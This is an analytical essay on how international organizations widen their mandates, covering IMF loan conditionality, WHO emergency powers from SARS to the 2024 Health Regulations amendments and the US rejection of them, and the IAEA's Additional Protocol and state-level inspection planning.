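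Executive directors had already agreed, when they reviewed the guidelines in 2005, that counting conditions was "at best a crude metric". The evaluators' data partly support them. Compliance fell as a programme spread over more sectors, but not as the number of conditions rose. Romania had 46 conditions per programme-year, and its officials told the evaluators that this was not a problem. A government may well find one order to sell its electricity company more intrusive than ten requests for budget reports. The range of subjects is therefore a better measure of mandate expansion than the count, though counting was reasonable because the Board had itself asked for parsimony.

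### Why "critical" proved elastic

The 2002 test measures each condition against the goals of the programme, which the Fund and the borrower choose. If the goal is to restore the central bank's reserves within a year, few structural reforms are critical. If it is sustained growth and less poverty, one can argue for almost any of them. The evaluators found that most programmes had very broad goals and did not explain how conditions would help to achieve them. Staff disagreed about what the test required. About two-thirds of those surveyed thought that a condition had to fall within a core area, while about a fifth thought that it only had to be critical, whatever its subject.

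The same reasoning extends to governance and climate, which the Fund calls "macro-critical" issues. Corruption lowers tax revenue, which widens the deficit, and the deficit can cause a programme to fail. A flood can destroy crops and roads, and the country may then run out of foreign currency. These links are real, but in the WHO case the International Court of Justice refused to let an agency take up a subject merely because it could affect the agency's objectives. Requiring an issue to be "critical" should exclude the weaker links in the same way, but only if someone outside the lending process checks them.

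No outside body decides whether the Fund has interpreted its Articles of Agreement correctly. A member that disputes the Fund's interpretation must take the question to the Executive Board. It can appeal to the Board of Governors, on which every member has a seat, and the decision there is final. The Fund may ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on a legal question, but it has never done so. The guidelines on loan conditions are not part of the treaty. The Executive Board wrote them, decides whether a loan complies with them, and can change them by an ordinary decision, in which votes depend mostly on members' financial stakes in the Fund.

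Each programme also requires the government's fresh consent, given in a letter of intent that sets out its commitments. This safeguard protects a country least when it most needs the money, because a government with three weeks of reserves left can refuse a condition only by risking the loan.

Pakistan's current programmes show how widely the subjects of loan conditions now range. The government had to publish an assessment of governance and corruption before the Board would approve a recent payment, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. The finance ministry responded that many of the programme's measures came from reforms it had already begun and that the Fund had not imposed them. Pakistan also borrows from the Resilience and Sustainability Facility, which the Board created in 2022 for long-term problems such as climate change. The Fund entered this field without amending its Articles.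 Geo News' *IMF reaches staff-level agreement with Pakistan, paving way for up to $1.21bn* (2026) describes progress under that loan in building climate considerations into public investment planning.

### The case for wider conditions

Many payments crises have structural causes. Suppose a state electricity company sells power for less than it costs to produce and the treasury covers the loss. A condition that limits the budget deficit will not fix this. The government can meet the target by cutting the health budget or moving the loss to a state bank, and the company will need rescuing again the following year. The Fund therefore has good reason to ask about electricity prices if it wants to be repaid. The evaluators agreed that lasting adjustment often depends on reform of the wider public sector, but they thought the World Bank should lead that work.

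Much of the pressure for more conditions came from outside the staff. Donor governments used IMF programmes to monitor their own aid and debt relief, and members of the European Union wanted wide-ranging conditions for countries preparing to join. Some borrowing governments also asked for conditions, either to signal their intentions to donors or to overcome opponents at home. When the Board discussed individual loans, directors asked for more structural conditions far more often than they asked for fewer, although about half of their contributions asked for neither. A third of the staff surveyed said that directors had complained of too few conditions, and only 6 percent said they had complained of too many. The rival explanations of mandate growth are hard to separate here, but the theory that staff escaped the control of states fits this evidence poorly.

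About half of the staff surveyed believed that programmes often or very often left out critical conditions because they fell outside the core areas. The World Bank was withdrawing from privatization at the same time, so some necessary reforms may have had no sponsor. In *How to Gain the Most from Structural Conditionality of IMF-Supported Programs*, an IMF working paper, Andritzky, Munkacsi and Wang (2021) found that conditions concentrated on fiscal, monetary and financial matters rather than labour and product markets. This suggests that limiting conditions by subject had some lasting effect, and that critics who want deeper reform see that effect as a defect.

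The argument from structural causes is sound, but it justifies only conditions that address the cause of a particular crisis, not the use of a loan to monitor another organization's project. The evaluators found that conditions often worked well for such monitoring, and they asked whether the Fund should openly acknowledge it as a goal or use another instrument.

### The US complaint and the 2026 review

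On 23 April 2025 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the IMF of mission creep. Axios' *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank* (2025) reports him as saying that it spent "disproportionate time and resources" on climate change, gender and social issues. He argued that these agendas had weakened its core work. *Bessent accuses World Bank and IMF of climate ‘mission creep’* (Schonhardt, 2025) quotes him as saying that the IMF was "once unwavering" in promoting monetary cooperation and financial stability. Bessent did not threaten to withdraw the US, and Reuters (2025) reported that the administration was eager to work with the IMF and the World Bank as long as they stayed true to their missions.

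The complaint has some force, because a staff of economists has limited time and other institutions already work on climate policy. But the United States has not consistently favoured a narrow Fund. It strongly backed the 1998 Indonesian programme, including its conditions on cloves. The Center for Global Development's *For the Bretton Woods Institutions, “Staying True” Cannot Mean Standing Still* disputed the idea that an organization must stay as it was to be loyal to its mission.

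The clearest response from within the Fund came in 2026, when the Executive Board discussed an evaluation of the Fund's climate work. Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate into IMF surveillance and lending* (2026) quotes the Board's summary, in which "a few Directors" questioned whether this work had crowded out the core mandate. Most directors wanted continued support for the climate work. The United States, the largest shareholder, has about a sixth of the votes, which is enough to block an amendment to the Articles, which needs 85 percent, but not an ordinary Board decision. A large member therefore has less power to stop an expansion made by interpretation than one made by amendment.

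The IMF Board concluded its latest review of conditionality on 24 September 2026, after staff studied 132 programmes approved between 2018 and 2024. The IMF describes the outcome as targeted changes to make programmes more realistic, more flexible in a shock and more focused on critical reforms. The 2002 guidelines still apply. The Fund has given its staff similar advice before. The IMF's *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019) led to a call for conditions better fitted to each country, and IMF guidance in 2024 again told staff to improve the focus and depth of conditions. In December 2024 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office reported that the Fund's exceptionally large loans still had many conditions meant to promote growth, and that it was unclear whether these were critical to stabilizing the economy.

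Outside groups wanted different things from the 2026 review. Transparency International's *2026 Review of IMF Program Design and Conditionality* (2026) asked for more ambitious and enforceable anti-corruption conditions. Oxfam's *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era of structural adjustment"* (2026) objected mainly to large spending cuts at the start of a programme, a traditional macroeconomic condition clearly within the IMF's mandate. *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a Boston University review of the evidence, found that countries aligned with Western shareholders are more likely to get loans with less stringent conditions. A test as loose as "critical" makes such favouritism harder to detect, because staff can defend both a long list of conditions and a short one.

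*Making stabilisation last* (Geo News, 2026) reports the review's figures, which show better compliance than in the 1990s. Governments met more than 80 percent of structural conditions, on time or late. The improvement is smaller than it looks, since the comparable figure for 1995–2004 was already roughly three-quarters, counting conditions met late or in part. Only 27 percent of the reforms that the Fund had planned as a sequence went deeper at each step. Follow-up was often limited for conditions on trade and state-owned companies, two areas from which the Fund had begun to withdraw after 2000.

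## The World Health Organization and emergency powers

The best-known expansion of the World Health Organization's role took a few weeks in the spring of 2003, during the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). WHO staff advised travellers to avoid particular places and publicly criticized a member government, without first asking the members for authority to do either. In 2005 the members gave much of this practice a legal basis and set limits on it. Since COVID-19 a few governments, above all the United States, have objected that the limits do not protect them.

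### SARS and the rules of 1969

SARS, a new form of pneumonia, appeared in southern China in November 2002. It spread to 32 areas around the world, infected 8,096 people and killed 774 of them. The International Health Regulations, the WHO's binding rules on the spread of disease between countries, then dated from 1969 and covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Under these rules, as Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) explains in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, the WHO could publish only information that the affected state had approved, so a government could in effect veto the announcement of an outbreak on its territory.

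Gro Harlem Brundtland, the director-general, stopped waiting for approval, and in April 2003 the WHO recommended that travellers postpone all but essential trips to Hong Kong and China's Guangdong province. Over the next few weeks it extended the advice to ten areas in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Canada, sometimes against the explicit wishes of the government concerned. It also publicly rebuked China for its handling of the outbreak. China had withheld information, which the 1969 rules entitled it to do. The Washington Post later compared the WHO to the "natural if unelected leader of a crowded lifeboat".

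Kreuder-Sonnen concludes that the WHO had no legal or political mandate for these actions. The Regulations gave it none, but its constitution lists providing health information and advice among its functions, and no traveller or government had to follow the advice. The better objection is that governments had agreed to share information on certain terms, which WHO staff then disregarded. Travel warnings can also empty a city's hotels even though they are not legally binding.

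The disease stopped passing between people within months of its discovery, and most governments regarded the response as a success. In late May 2003, with the outbreak still under way, the World Health Assembly asked the director-general to take account of unofficial reports of disease and to alert other countries when necessary, which the WHO's staff had already begun to do.

### The 2005 Regulations

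Talks on new Regulations had stalled for years before SARS, and the outbreak gave the secretariat a successful example to cite. The Assembly adopted the revised text in 2005, and it took effect in 2007. It applies to any event that could spread disease internationally. States must notify the WHO of a potential emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO may also use reports from other sources, but must ask the government concerned to verify them. If that government refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the WHO may share the information with other states.

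The main new power is to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that threatens other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The director-general consults the country where the outbreak is. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours that it is an emergency, the director-general must put the question to an Emergency Committee, a panel of outside experts. If they agree, the committee still advises on what to recommend. The director-general picks the panel from a standing roster, and it should include at least one expert nominated by the affected country. The committee only advises, so the director-general makes the final decision and can declare an emergency even if the affected country objects.

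After declaring an emergency, the director-general issues temporary recommendations, such as screening departing passengers or quarantining people who may have been exposed. The Regulations define these as "non-binding advice". They expire automatically after three months unless the director-general extends them, for up to three months at a time. Even with extensions, they may not continue beyond the second annual Health Assembly after the declaration. These time limits don't apply to the power to declare emergencies, which is permanent.

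The expiry rule has been weaker in practice than its wording suggests. The director-general declared polio an emergency in May 2014 and was still renewing the recommendations more than ten years later. The limit of two Assemblies allows this only if each review counts as a new declaration. The renewals are defensible, since polio was still spreading and each one required a new review of the evidence. But the director-general both issued the recommendations and decided whether to renew them, and a sunset clause restrains a body much more when someone else has to vote for the renewal. The WHO can also issue standing recommendations for long-term risks. These recommendations do not expire automatically, and the WHO issued them for COVID-19 in 2023 after that emergency ended.

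Even so, the 2005 text placed more limits on Brundtland's successors than she had faced. She did not have to consult a panel before issuing a travel warning, and her warnings had no expiry date.

### Authority leaps

Kreuder-Sonnen calls the WHO's conduct in 2003 an "authority leap" rather than "mission creep." Mission creep is usually described as slow and hard to see, with staff gaining power because states are not watching closely, whereas the WHO acted abruptly and in full view. He identifies two elements of an authority leap. The organization's executive takes on functions that belong to another organ, as when the WHO's staff issued emergency recommendations that the Assembly had never authorized. It also restricts the rights of those subject to its authority, here China's right to control information about its own outbreak. The organization justifies both by necessity, which makes objections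 hard to sustain while people are frightened.

On this account, a leap needs at least the tacit consent of the most powerful members, because they could otherwise cut off funds or reject the organization's authority. The SARS measures hurt China and Canada, while the other powerful states lost nothing and gained protection from the disease. The UN Security Council's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 had followed a similar pattern. Within three weeks, the Council ordered every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism, although only a minority had ratified the treaty containing those rules. The United States, which already had such laws, drafted most of the resolution.

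Kreuder-Sonnen then gives several reasons why emergency powers tend to become permanent. The states that allowed the expansion of authority usually benefit from it and have the most influence over what happens next. Rules requiring unanimity or a large majority make the expansion hard to reverse. International courts rarely intervene, and international law can change to allow a practice that enough states support. A successful precedent is also persuasive in itself, which he thinks was the main factor at the WHO.

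He says less about when states take such powers back, beyond that it depends on whether the losers can muster more power than the winners. In his example of a failed attempt, a group of mostly non-aligned states, including Brazil, India and Pakistan, tried in 2004 to stop the Security Council from legislating for the world again, but obtained only a few changes of wording. He also argues that an emergency can justify a temporary measure but not its permanent adoption, which needs some form of democratic approval.

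SARS fits the first half of this theory very well but the second half less well, because the WHO's emergency powers became permanent through an open negotiation. The Assembly adopted the text, and any state could have rejected it. Kreuder-Sonnen replies, in effect, that some states agreed only grudgingly because the WHO had already used such powers in practice. That is probably true, but it is also true of much ordinary lawmaking, and the members obtained limits in return.

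### Influenza in 2009 and COVID-19

The WHO first used its new powers in April 2009, when Margaret Chan, then director-general, declared an emergency over a new strain of H1N1 influenza. Its members had granted these powers four years earlier, so the WHO was not expanding its own authority. The controversy concerned effects that the Regulations did not mention. Several European governments had signed contracts that obliged them to buy vaccine once the WHO declared a pandemic. The WHO declared one in June under a separate alert scale, and the virus then proved milder than many had feared.

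The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of a lack of transparency and raised the possibility that drug companies had influenced it. The WHO had added to the suspicion by keeping the names of its Emergency Committee members secret until the emergency ended. A review panel reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticized the secrecy. The WHO now publishes the names. Member states did not take back any of the WHO's emergency powers.

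COVID-19 is a harder case for the theory, because the crisis was far larger than SARS, yet the WHO was more cautious. It declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, a week after its committee had split on the question. It could not force China to provide faster or fuller information. It also did not recommend closing borders completely or confining whole populations. Many governments took these measures on their own authority, using their own coercive powers.

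This shows how little Kreuder-Sonnen's theory predicts, though it does not refute him, since he says that the conditions for a leap are still unknown. The WHO may have shown restraint because officials with a lawful procedure have less need to improvise, or because Brundtland was unusually willing to confront a powerful member. Kreuder-Sonnen notes that the WHO "famously failed to live up to expectations" in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, which also suggests that having an emergency power does not guarantee its use.

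### The 2024 amendments and the opt-out

After COVID-19, many governments thought the Regulations were too weak. The United States and forty other members first proposed revisions in early 2022, according to *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024). Governments later submitted more than 300 proposals, dropped most of them, and adopted the rest by consensus on 1 June 2024.

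The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The director-general declares it by the same procedure as an ordinary emergency, but only for a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

- it has spread widely within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
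- it requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action, involving all of government and society.

The declaration has few legal consequences of its own. The director-general can issue the same non-binding recommendations, with the same expiry dates, as in an ordinary emergency. In either kind of emergency, the WHO must work to remove barriers to countries' access to vaccines and other health products. States must help, but only as far as their laws and resources allow.

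The new label could have more legal effect later because the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the Assembly adopted in May 2025, relies on declarations made under the Regulations. Once the treaty is in force, its parties will have duties, including on the supply of vaccines, when the director-general determines that there is a pandemic emergency. Codex food standards gained legal weight in much the same way when a trade agreement referred to them.

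Some other changes enlarge the WHO's role slightly. For example, when a government refuses to cooperate over a serious outbreak, the Regulations now say that the WHO "should" share information with other states, where the 2005 text said "may". The members also set up a committee of governments to support compliance. A mechanism to improve compliance had been one of Washington's priorities, according to KFF's *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.* (2024), but the committee is consultative and has no power to punish.

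Amendments to the Regulations bind every party that does not object in time, since silence counts as consent. A state can reject them or enter a reservation, which exempts it from particular provisions. The United States entered a reservation when it accepted the 2005 Regulations, citing its federal system among other concerns. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental policy organization of developing countries, contrasts this opt-out procedure with the Pandemic Agreement, which binds only states that ratify it.

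In 2022 the members adopted an amendment that shortened the time states have to object to a change from eighteen months to ten, counted from the day the director-general notifies them of it. Four states (Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia) rejected that amendment and so kept the longer period. For the others, the deadline for objecting to the 2024 amendments was 19 July 2025, and the amendments took effect two months later.

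Eleven states, including the Netherlands, rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve new obligations first, and they intended to withdraw their rejections afterwards. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, had political objections, mostly about sovereignty. The shorter period for rejecting amendments was meant to bring changes into force faster, but it seems to have pushed some willing governments into formal rejection. The period has to be long enough for a legislature to act, because otherwise a state's failure to object is poor evidence that it consents.

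### The American rejection

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced the US rejection of the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. The Department of Health and Human Services press release, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), claimed that the amended Regulations would let the WHO "order global lockdowns", restrict travel and impose any other measures it chose. Kennedy repeated the claim in a video and added that the text laid the groundwork for global medical surveillance.

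The two secretaries did not mention lockdowns in their formal joint statement, which HHS published the same day. They objected that the amendments expand the WHO's role in emergencies and give it "undue influence" on American health policy. They also called the wording vague, warned of responses that focus on "political issues like solidarity", and complained that the amendments do too little about Chinese political influence on the WHO during outbreaks. They wrote that public health policy should reflect the will of the American people, not that of "unelected global actors".

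Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, replied that the organization had never had the power to mandate lockdowns or travel restrictions. *US Rejection of International Rules on Health Threats is Based on 'Inaccuracies'* (Cullinan, 2025) reports his view that the amendments were about cooperation among states and "not about empowering WHO". He accepted that every member had the right to reject them. Lawrence Gostin, a Georgetown University law professor who helped draft the amendments, said that Kennedy's claims were untrue and that the text expressly protects national sovereignty.

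FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reached the same conclusion in *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025). The site asked HHS which provision would let the WHO order countries to act and received no answer. Ayelet Berman, a law professor in Singapore, told FactCheck.org that the Regulations do not require digital health documents either, because states may keep using paper.

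The replies are correct on the law. Gostin has an interest in defending his own work, but the text does define recommendations as non-binding advice and affirms each state's "sovereign right to legislate" on health. The press release's complaint about a rushed process is also weak, because the negotiations lasted more than a year and an American was among the vice-chairs. The complaint about public input had more substance. KFF found that governments held much of the negotiation behind closed doors and seldom released drafts.

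### Legal power and informal influence

WHO members had tried to settle the question of the organization's power in the Pandemic Agreement two months before the American rejection. Under Article 22, nothing in the agreement gives the WHO secretariat authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies, or to require vaccination or lockdowns. This blocks the legal argument that a body responsible for pandemics must have an implied power to impose quarantines. But the clause covers only the agreement. The American complaint was about the Regulations, where similar protection depends on the definition of a recommendation and on the sentence about sovereignty.

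A more direct denial in the Regulations would probably have changed little. In his video Kennedy conceded that many of the amendments "are phrased to be non-binding", but argued that many countries would find them hard to resist in practice. This claim about influence is more serious than the one about lockdowns. Berman told FactCheck.org that a government that ignores a recommendation may face criticism abroad and at home, so the advice can shape what governments do.

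In 2003, the WHO's travel advice could affect a city's economy because travellers listened to it. In 2009, its pandemic declaration triggered purchases because governments had written it into their contracts. The WHO didn't need a power to command in either case, so a clause denying it that power would not have prevented these effects.

Evidence from COVID-19 suggests that this influence has limits. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, pointed out that several states closed their borders and confined their populations when the WHO was recommending neither. The WHO probably has the most influence in countries that rely on it for technical help and the least in rich countries with large health agencies. Kennedy's argument therefore applies least to the United States, which had already announced its withdrawal from the organization.

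Gostin also accused Kennedy of wanting it "both ways", because Kennedy condemned the WHO both for having enforcement powers and for failing to use them against China. The two complaints contradict each other if they concern the same power. But a government could consistently want the WHO to extract more information from states and give them less policy advice. The 2005 Regulations combined these two functions, and the 2024 amendments did little to separate them.

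The same concern about influence came up at the UN in October 2026, when the General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against it. Cullinan (2026) reports in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* that the US delegate objected to references to the Regulations and the Pandemic Agreement, on the grounds that this language sought to commit states to agreements they had not joined. A political declaration cannot legally do that, but it can help make an agreement look like the accepted standard, which other governments may then expect everyone to meet.

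### The position in late 2026

The United States regards its withdrawal from the WHO as effective from 22 January 2026. It left with dues unpaid, and the organization already depended heavily on voluntary contributions. Withdrawal did not by itself end its obligations under the Regulations. WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization*, a 2026 presentation, still lists the country as a party to the earlier version, without the amendments. The amendments were then in force for 184 of 197 parties. Canada was one of the states that had rejected them, but it has since accepted them, and they took effect there on 19 May 2026.

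The opt-out therefore worked as its drafters intended. A state that objected to the amendments was not bound by them, and they took effect for the others. The drawback is that different versions of the Regulations now apply to different countries. If the director-general declares a pandemic emergency, some parties will not have accepted that category.

The Pandemic Agreement is not in force and cannot open for signature until WHO's member states adopt an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products developed from them. They missed the original deadline of May 2026, and two more weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

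The dispute over the annex is mainly about who gets vaccines. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to a target of 20 percent of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute describes the divide in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). Richer countries want scientists to have fast and easy access to data on new pathogens. Poorer countries, which waited a long time for COVID-19 vaccines, want firm guarantees before they share samples or data. Some propose a closed database open only to users who sign contracts with the WHO. Such contracts would give the WHO legal power over companies, but not over national laws.

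Critics of the agreement have also objected to how it could be ratified. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, published by the right-wing Canadian outlet Rebel News, quotes Article 22's ban on the secretariat imposing mandates and lockdowns and does not dispute it. It criticizes the Canadian cabinet's ability to ratify the agreement without a vote in parliament. No clause about the secretariat's powers can resolve that objection, because each country decides for itself who consents to a treaty.

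## The International Atomic Energy Agency and inspections beyond declared sites

When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wanted wider inspection powers in the 1990s, it wrote a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, that binds only the states that ratify it. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are modeled on the agency, which has worked from Vienna since 1957 and checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Many states have accepted the protocol, but several of those that worry other governments most have not. The agency also changed how it plans inspections without asking states for new consent, and that change caused a longer dispute.

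### What inspectors could do before 1991

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153 after its document number. Under it, the state accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material, mainly uranium and plutonium, in all its peaceful activities, solely to verify that none of it goes into weapons.

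Safeguards worked like an audit. A state declared what nuclear material it had and where, and inspectors verified this by counting fuel rods, weighing containers and checking seals and cameras. On routine visits they could go only to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities. If a research centre had ten buildings and the state had declared nuclear material in two, the inspectors had no routine right to enter the other eight.

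The standard text also allows "special inspections" when the agency considers a state's information inadequate. Inspectors can then ask to visit other places, but they need the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments that oversee the agency's work, can declare access urgent and eventually report the state to the UN Security Council. Before 1991 the agency had never used this power to visit an undeclared site.

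Iraq had an agreement of this kind, and inspectors regularly checked the declared material at its Tuwaitha research centre. Iraq did some of its secret weapons work in other buildings on the same site and enriched uranium elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council uncovered the programme. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), analysts at the US Congressional Research Service, write that the annual inspections of declared facilities had left it "virtually undetected". Those inspections missed the programme because they checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, and the declaration was incomplete.

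The agency already had some legal basis for checking whether states' declarations were complete. INFCIRC/153 gives it the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. The Board reaffirmed that right in 1992, and in March 1995 it stated that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations.

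North Korea soon showed that this right was of little use against a state that refused access. The amount of plutonium it said it had produced did not match the inspectors' samples, and in February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, but the inspectors did not get access to the sites.

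### Programme 93+2

At the end of 1993 the IAEA secretariat began Programme 93+2, named after its starting year and the two years it was supposed to take. The secretariat listed measures for finding undeclared material and sorted them by legal authority. According to the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), the secretariat thought existing agreements allowed some of the measures, while others might need "complementary legal authority".

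The same technique could fall into both groups. In environmental sampling, an inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles that reveal what kind of nuclear work has gone on nearby. The agency could do this in a declared facility without new consent because the inspector already had a right to be there, but sampling in an undeclared factory required a new right of entry. The agency did not need anyone's permission to use satellite images.

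The agency also asked for earlier information about new plants. Under the original rule, Code 3.1, states normally had to send design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when a plant might be almost finished. In 1992 the Board asked for it as soon as a state decided to build. States accept this newer rule, called "modified Code 3.1", in the technical arrangements attached to their safeguards agreements.

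In June 1995 the Board took note of the plan to apply the measures that existing agreements allowed. It handled the measures they did not allow through a treaty negotiation. The secretariat consulted governments for a year, then a committee open to all members negotiated the text, and the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997.

By the reasoning in *Reparation for Injuries*, a lawyer could have argued that a duty to cover all nuclear material implied a power to search for it anywhere, without negotiation. But North Korea had just refused a power that was written down, and an implied one would have been even easier to refuse. Negotiation also let countries with large nuclear industries, such as Germany and Japan, write in protection for commercial secrets.

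### What the Protocol adds

A state that accepts the Protocol must:

- report on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and give inspectors access to it
- provide information about every building on a nuclear site and open any of them at short notice
- report fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and give access to it
- report the manufacture and export of sensitive nuclear equipment, and give access to the places where it is made or imported
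- let inspectors take environmental samples beyond declared locations when the agency considers it necessary
- simplify the approval of inspectors, issue multiple-entry visas and let inspectors use modern communications.

The rule on buildings directly addresses the problem at Tuwaitha. The negotiators also limited the new powers. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. The state can restrict what inspectors see to protect trade secrets, as long as they can still answer their question. The agency may not check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so at most locations beyond nuclear sites it needs a specific question or inconsistency to justify a visit.

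A state with a standard NPT agreement can refuse an additional protocol, but if it accepts one, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* requires it to include all the measures in the model. This has kept the obligations nearly uniform, unlike those under the International Health Regulations. The recognized nuclear-weapon states may choose which measures to accept, and states without nuclear weapons have long resented this difference.

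### Who has accepted it

According to the IAEA (2025), 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an additional protocol in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 138 had standard NPT agreements, and the other six were the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and India. Protocols entered into force in Guinea and Somalia in 2026 (European Union, 2026), which brings the total to at least 146.

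A state that accepts a protocol can benefit from less frequent inspections of its declared facilities once the IAEA reaches what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Without a protocol, the agency concludes only that the declared material is in peaceful use. The evaluation is slow, and the IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both a standard agreement and a protocol in 2024.

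Brazil, Argentina, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela had no Additional Protocol in force in mid-2025. Brazil points out that it and Argentina already inspect each other through a joint agency, and it wants to protect its enrichment technology and nuclear submarine project. It also objects to taking on more duties while the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals. Egypt refuses new commitments while Israel stays outside the NPT. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a state has something to hide, but without a protocol the agency can say little about undeclared activity there.

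States that refuse the Protocol also come under pressure. The European Union calls the safeguards agreement and the Protocol together "the current verification standard under the NPT", and some exporters of nuclear technology make the Protocol a condition of supply. Many non-aligned governments reply that a voluntary step should not become an obligation through repetition. Their concern is reasonable, since subsequent practice carries legal weight. But the Protocol has remained voluntary so far, and no state has become bound by it through silence.

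### Planning inspections for the state as a whole

The agency meanwhile changed how it used the powers it had. Since the late 1980s, it had planned inspections using "safeguards criteria", which fixed how often and how thoroughly inspectors checked each type of facility. In applying them, the agency assumed that any state might have everything else it needed to build a bomb. Two countries with the same kind of reactor therefore got much the same inspections, even if only one knew how to extract plutonium from the spent fuel.

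Under the "state-level concept", the agency plans for each country as a whole. Analysts list every technically plausible way the state could obtain material for a weapon and rank these paths by importance. They then set detection objectives for each path and choose inspection measures to meet them. The IAEA gives the example of a state with only a reactor. Such a state could divert spent fuel and extract plutonium at a secret plant, so the agency might study its published research, take samples at its research institutes and, if the state has accepted the Protocol, visit other locations.

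The agency began drawing up individual plans in 2001 for states with the broader conclusion. In its safeguards report for 2004, it introduced the term "state-level concept" to the Board and announced that it would extend the concept to all other states with standard agreements. By 2013 it had plans for 53 states.

The practical case for the change was strong. Over five years the agency had taken on 14 percent more nuclear material and 136 more facilities and other locations without a matching increase in resources. A fixed schedule also kept inspectors busy in countries with large, well-documented nuclear industries, where they were unlikely to find anything.

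### The objections of 2012 to 2014

At the agency's General Conference in September 2012, Russia and several other states objected that the Board had never approved the concept and that the secretariat had explained it badly. They argued that if inspectors treated countries differently, political judgements could replace technical ones, especially where the agency relied on intelligence from a few governments. States without a protocol also suspected that the concept would give inspectors the access a protocol grants. Russia had little reason to fear inspections itself, since it has nuclear weapons and only offers selected facilities for safeguards. It seems to have worried more that Western intelligence would lead inspectors to focus on its partners.

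The conference asked for a report, and the secretariat made its first attempt in August 2013. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer who defended the concept, called the response "decidedly vitriolic" and complained that some states were using the dispute to reopen measures in place since the early 1990s. A critic writing in Arms Control Law's *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013) was pleased that so many states had opposed mentioning the concept in that year's safeguards resolution.

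The secretariat then invited written comments and held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014. The resulting paper, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), gave the Board several assurances:

- The concept creates no new rights or obligations for states or the agency and does not change how the agency interprets existing ones.
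- It is "not a substitute" for the Protocol, and the agency will not use it to obtain the Protocol's information and access from a state that has not accepted it.
- Only six factors about a state may shape its plan, all of them technical: its type of agreement and the agency's past conclusion, its nuclear fuel cycle, its own accounting system, which measures are feasible there, its cooperation, and the agency's experience in the country.
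- The analysis of possible paths to a weapon involves no judgement about whether the state intends to follow one.
- The agency will consult each state about its plan, and will check information from third parties before using it.

The closed list of factors was probably the most useful concession. A government that suspects bias can ask which of the six factors justified an extra inspection, and "hostile foreign policy" is not one of them. The General Conference has repeated the main assurances in its annual safeguards resolutions since 2014, so objectors have a text to cite. But the secretariat writes the plans as internal documents, and no outside body checks whether it keeps to the list. The secretariat also asked the Board only to "take note" of both papers, so the Board never formally approved the concept.

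The promise not to change any interpretation satisfied governments that accepted the Board's decisions of the early 1990s on completeness, but not those that thought the Board had already read INFCIRC/153 too broadly. In Arms Control Law's *Supplementary Document to the IAEA DG's 2013 Report* (2014), the critic wrote that his view of the programme was basically unchanged. The IAEA aims to detect undeclared material in every state with a standard agreement, yet it concedes that without the Protocol it lacks the means to give credible assurance that there is none. It had widened its task by interpretation, but it obtained many of the necessary tools only where states agreed to provide them.

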